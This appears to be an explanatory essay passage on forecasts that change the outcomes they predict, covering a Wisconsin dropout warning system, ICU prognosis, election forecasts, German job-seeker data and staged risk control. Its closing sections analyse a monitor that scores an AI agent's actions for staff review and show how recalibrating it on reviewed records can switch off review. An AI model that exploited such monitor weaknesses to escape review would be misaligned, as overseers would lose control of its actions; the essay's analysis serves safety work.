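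A change in accuracy is just as ambiguous. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave middle-school students a score for their chance of graduating on time. Its AUC was estimated at 0.86 in early work and was 0.80 in later use. By the reasoning of van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC would fall if schools had begun to help high-risk students and the help worked. But the early estimate may have been too high, or the students may have changed.

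### The Wisconsin dropout system

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 Wisconsin students who received a score in eighth grade. The state labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. About 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. The system sorted students well, but these figures don't measure how the labels affected graduation, because the groups already differed before the students were labelled.

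The scores were also badly calibrated and consistently too low. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students had scores of around 35% and non-White students around 60%. A successful warning system would produce this pattern, but so would a model that was always too pessimistic.

The cut-offs between labels help to isolate a label's effect on graduation. In most cases, a student with a score just below 0.755 got the high-risk label, and one just above it got the moderate label. Students on either side of the cut-off are nearly identical, so a jump in the graduation rate there is probably due to the label. Perdomo and colleagues applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to students within 0.01 of each cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

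| Change of label | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates point towards a self-defeating forecast, which is what the state wanted, but both intervals include zero. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. To have a good chance of distinguishing it from zero, the same design would need roughly four times as many students, or about sixteen year groups instead of four, but the system ran only from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

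Even so, the estimates help to explain the low scores. Together they suggest that moving a student from low to high risk adds about 7 points to the chance of graduating, while the scores were too low by 20 to 45 points in the example above. Unless help works far better for students well below the cut-offs, most of the error was in the model from the start. (The response may also have entered the model. The 2020–21 version learnt from five earlier year groups, and three of them had already received scores.)

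The design measures the effect of a label at the cut-off, so it gives little information about a student with a score of 0.3. It also doesn't identify which kind of help worked, because the state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but didn't require this or systematically record what the schools did. Even a more precise estimate would combine the effect of the label with that of an unknown mixture of tutoring, counselling and no help.

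Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have targeted help just as well without individual forecasts, using only facts about schools and districts, since five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. If so, the help might be valuable even though the individual forecasts add almost nothing. To detect this, a trial would have to compare the forecasts with a simpler way of allocating the same help, not just with no forecasts.

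### Prognosis and the withdrawal of life support

In intensive care, hiding a computer's forecast may not keep forecasts from influencing outcomes, because doctors also make their own. When they expect a patient to die or never wake, they may advise the family to withdraw life support.

Suppose 100 patients in a coma have a forecast survival of 3%. Doctors withdraw life support from 90 of them, and all 90 die. Of the other ten, three survive, so survival is 3%, as forecast. If doctors had continued life support for everyone, the number of survivors could have been anything from 3 to 93. If the whole group had survived at the same 30% rate as those ten, there would have been 30 survivors, but families and doctors probably continued treatment for the patients with the best chances, so the true number is likely lower.

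Suppose the hospital hides the computer's forecast for a random half of such patients, and survival is 3% in both halves. The trial has shown that the computer's forecast makes no difference to doctors who are already pessimistic, but not that the patients would have died with continued treatment.

Testing the prognosis itself requires changing how doctors respond to it. For example, hospitals chosen at random could wait a fixed number of days before discussing withdrawal of treatment on grounds of prognosis, while the others followed usual practice. Any extra survivors in the hospitals that waited would measure the lives lost by acting on the prognosis early. A count of deaths after withdrawal can't replace the trial, since some of those patients would have died anyway. The trial wouldn't settle what doctors should do, because some families refuse prolonged treatment, and some survivors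 have disabilities that they or their families consider worse than death.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Researchers can randomise who sees an election forecast, for instance by sending it to only some voters, and then check public records to see who voted. The effects are probably small, and a study needs about 38,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in a turnout of 60%. Asking people whether they intend to vote is cheaper, but a forecast may change their intentions without changing whether they vote.

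Turnout can change without changing the candidates' vote shares. Suppose 52% of the electorate support one candidate, and 60% of each side would vote. If a confident forecast lowers turnout by one percentage point on both sides, her share stays at 52%. If it lowers turnout only among her supporters, her share falls to about 51.6%. So an experiment on whether a forecast is self-defeating has to measure the effect on each side's turnout separately, which requires even more participants.

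Such an experiment also misses most of the reaction function. It compares voters who received one more forecast with voters who did not, but both groups may already have seen other forecasts. Donors, journalists and campaigns also react to public forecasts, and their reactions affect both groups. Estimating g for a published national forecast would require whole regions that hadn't seen it, and few forecasts stay within one region.

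### Job training in Germany

When a job centre moves its forecasts from a trial to general use, the wider population may react to them differently from the people in the trial. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample it learnt from when either or both react. In the worst case the theory allows, the sample makes the forecasts come true and the population does the opposite. The limits loosen as a larger share of people in the sample have their data changed, so an organisation whose forecasts affect more people can be less sure of what it has learnt.

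One illustration of the limits uses German administrative records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Of these, 1,816, or 3%, had at least one change in their recorded data within 14 days. With 95% probability, the model's average loss on new job seekers exceeds its loss on the training data by at most about 0.3, where loss is the negative logarithmic score, using natural logarithms. Sampling error contributes about 0.01 to this limit, and the changes in people's data contribute the rest.

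This guarantee is weak. Forecasting 50% for everybody gives a loss of 0.69. If one worker in five stays unemployed, forecasting 20% for everybody gives a loss of 0.50, and adding 0.3 raises it to 0.80, which is worse than forecasting 50%. The limit also applies only to new job seekers whom the forecasts haven't affected, so it doesn't cover a national roll-out.

For that case, Rodemann and colleagues use another 41,585 people and simulate a policy that trains between 1% and 50% of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They assume that everyone who gets training finds a job. The limit then loosens as the job centre trains more people.

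Neither calculation measures an effect of a forecast on unemployment. The records don't include any forecasts that caseworkers used, so the 1,816 changes may have had nothing to do with forecasting. In the simulation, the effect of training is an assumption. Rodemann and colleagues present the work as an illustration of their mathematics, and it is best read that way. The Wisconsin study is better evidence of a forecast's effect, which it estimates at about 5 points, although the true effect may be zero.

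### Recalibrating in stages

An organisation that can't run a trial could start with a very cautious rule and gradually relax it. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for doing this with a guarantee at every stage. The procedure is intended for models that users can't inspect, including large language models, and needs only the model's scores.

The user sets a threshold λ, where a higher λ means more caution, and a limit α on the average loss. In lending, a higher λ means that the bank approves fewer applications automatically and sends more to human reviewers. At the most cautious setting it reviews everything, and the loss from automatic approval is zero. The procedure starts there and repeats these steps:

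1. Use the current threshold and collect n new cases with their outcomes.
2. For each lower threshold, calculate what the average loss would have been on those cases.
3. Add an allowance for sampling error, and a second allowance equal to τ times the distance from the current threshold.
4. Move to the lowest threshold at which the total is no more than α. Stop when the move is too small to matter.

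The allowance in τ covers people's reaction to the new threshold, which isn't yet in the data. Li and colleagues assume that the distribution of losses shifts by at most γ for each unit of change in the threshold, and they require τ to be at least γ. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss stays within α at every stage. The final loss is also no more than a chosen amount Δα below α, so the procedure doesn't stop at a needlessly cautious threshold.

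An invented bank shows why the second allowance matters. The bank wants automatic approvals that end in default to be at most 1% of all applications. Its data suggest that 4% of automatically approved applicants default, whatever share u the bank approves. But applicants who learn the rule adjust their applications, and this adds another 4 points to the default rate. If the allowance for sampling error is 0.2 points, a bank that ignores the reaction will approve 20% automatically, since 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.002 = 0.01. Defaults then come to 1.6% of applications, well over the limit. With τ = 0.06, the staged procedure does this instead:

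| Stage | Share approved automatically | Defaults among all applications |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 0.64% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.77% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 0.79% |

The share approaches 10%, and defaults approach 0.8%, which is the limit less the allowance for sampling error.

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public credit dataset of about 150,000 people. They simulated applicants who lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 whenever doing so would gain them automatic approval. They balanced the classes to about equal size, set a limit of 0.3, and used 2,000 cases per stage. They calculated that γ was at most 1.38. With τ at 1 or 2, almost all runs ended within the promised range. Somewhat smaller values of τ also worked, but somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2 the failure rate rose above the 10% that the guarantee allowed. A second experiment limited the average of the worst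 10% of losses. It needed 10,000 cases per stage, and its runs also ended within the limits.

The method met the theorem's guarantee in an experiment where the experimenters specified the reaction themselves. In practice γ is usually unknown, and Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough τ. No moderate τ is safe if a small change in the threshold can set off a large reaction, such as the launch of a website that teaches applicants how to pass.

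Evidence from a cut-off can help estimate the strength of the reaction. In a lending example, Mahrous and Di Pietro show that the strength of the reaction to a moving threshold is at most the effect of the decision on one person times the density of people near the threshold. In Wisconsin, the 1,888 students near the high-risk cut-off spanned a score range of 0.02. If the districts in the analysis had between half and all of the 215,000 students, the density was between about 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying by the estimated effect of 4.8 points gives a strength of 0.02 to 0.04, and the top of the confidence interval gives at most 0.1. Moving the cut-off by 0.1 would then change the state's graduation rate by no more than about one point. The change would be larger if the cut-off moved into the high scores, where students are more concentrated.

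### A score that looks wrong because the review worked

The staged procedure requires the outcomes that reviewed cases would have had without review. A dataset of past loans records an outcome for every borrower. Once the procedure is in use, however, a review may change a case's outcome, and the recorded outcome is then not the one the procedure requires.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent that takes 100,000 actions a month, such as editing files and sending messages. A separate monitoring model gives each action a probability of causing harm, and staff review every action with a score of 5% or more. They stop nine out of ten harmful actions.

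| Score | Actions | Harmful without review | Harmful in practice | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no review) | 99,000 | 99 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 20% (reviewed) | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 2% |

The 20% score is exactly right about what the agent would do if nobody intervened, but it looks ten times too high in the company's records. If an engineer recalibrates the monitor to match the records, the 1,000 risky actions score 2%, which is below the threshold, so nobody reviews them. The next month 200 of them cause harm, and the total rises from 119 to 299. Recalibrating again restores the 20% score and the review, and the cycle repeats, as in example B.

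A company using the staged procedure to decide whether to stop reviewing these actions would estimate the harm from the same records at 20 a month instead of 200. Only the allowance in τ could keep it from stopping the review by mistake. The theorem still holds if τ is large enough, because γ includes the harm that returns when the review stops. But anyone who chose τ from the records would make it much too small.

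There are several ways for the company to find the true rate:

- It can let a random 50 of the 1,000 actions through without review. About 10 would cause harm, which puts the rate between roughly 11% and 33% and so rules out 2%. This costs about nine harmful actions that staff would have stopped, which may be acceptable for misdirected messages and is not for deleted medical records.
- It can replay the flagged actions in a copy of its systems where nothing real can break. The result is only as good as the copy.
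- It can ask reviewers to record whether each action would have caused harm. Reviewers who see a score of 20% may look harder for harm and find it, which would make the score come true on paper. Hiding the scores, and mixing some low-scoring actions in with the flagged ones, would guard against this.

### What a safety claim should state

In the company's system, the monitor's scores are calibrated only if nobody reviews the actions. A reader told only that the scores are calibrated can't know how much harm to expect, or whether the scores will stay calibrated if the company changes how it uses them.

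The claim therefore needs to specify the deployment that produced the data: the version of the agent, the threshold, the users and the period. The most reliable data come from the system in use, collected after the developers have stopped changing the model. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if a forecaster calibrates her prediction sets on fresh data from her own deployment, and her model is within a distance ε of the stable one, the sets' coverage falls by at most Lε at the stable model. Here L is the strength of the reaction and is below 1. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.04, sets with 90% coverage would still have at least 88% coverage at the stable model. A claim about a pilot needs a similar argument before it can be extended to general release.

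The claim also has to describe how staff respond to flagged actions, because the monitor doesn't stop any harm by itself. Suppose the agent's use triples, so that the monitor flags 3,000 actions a month, 600 of them harmful, but staff can review only half. If 300 harmful actions go through unreviewed and staff miss another 30 among those they review, 330 get through, compared with 60 if staff had reviewed everything. A calibration test would give the same result as before, because the monitor's scores are no less accurate.

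A limit on the share of harmful actions counts a misdirected message and a deleted database equally, so a company can meet it while the worst cases get worse. Li and colleagues' version for the worst 10% of losses fits better where rare harms matter most, though it needs more data. A loss that counts only missed harms also ignores the burden of review. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 flagged actions are harmless, yet the safest policy by that measure would be to review all 100,000 actions.

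For the invented company, a usable claim might read: "In June, with this version of the agent and a review threshold of 5%, staff reviewed all flagged actions except 50 chosen at random. About 0.13% of all actions caused harm. Ten of the 50 unreviewed actions caused harm." A reader could work out how much the review helped, and would know to ask for new figures if the company raised the threshold or cut the staff.
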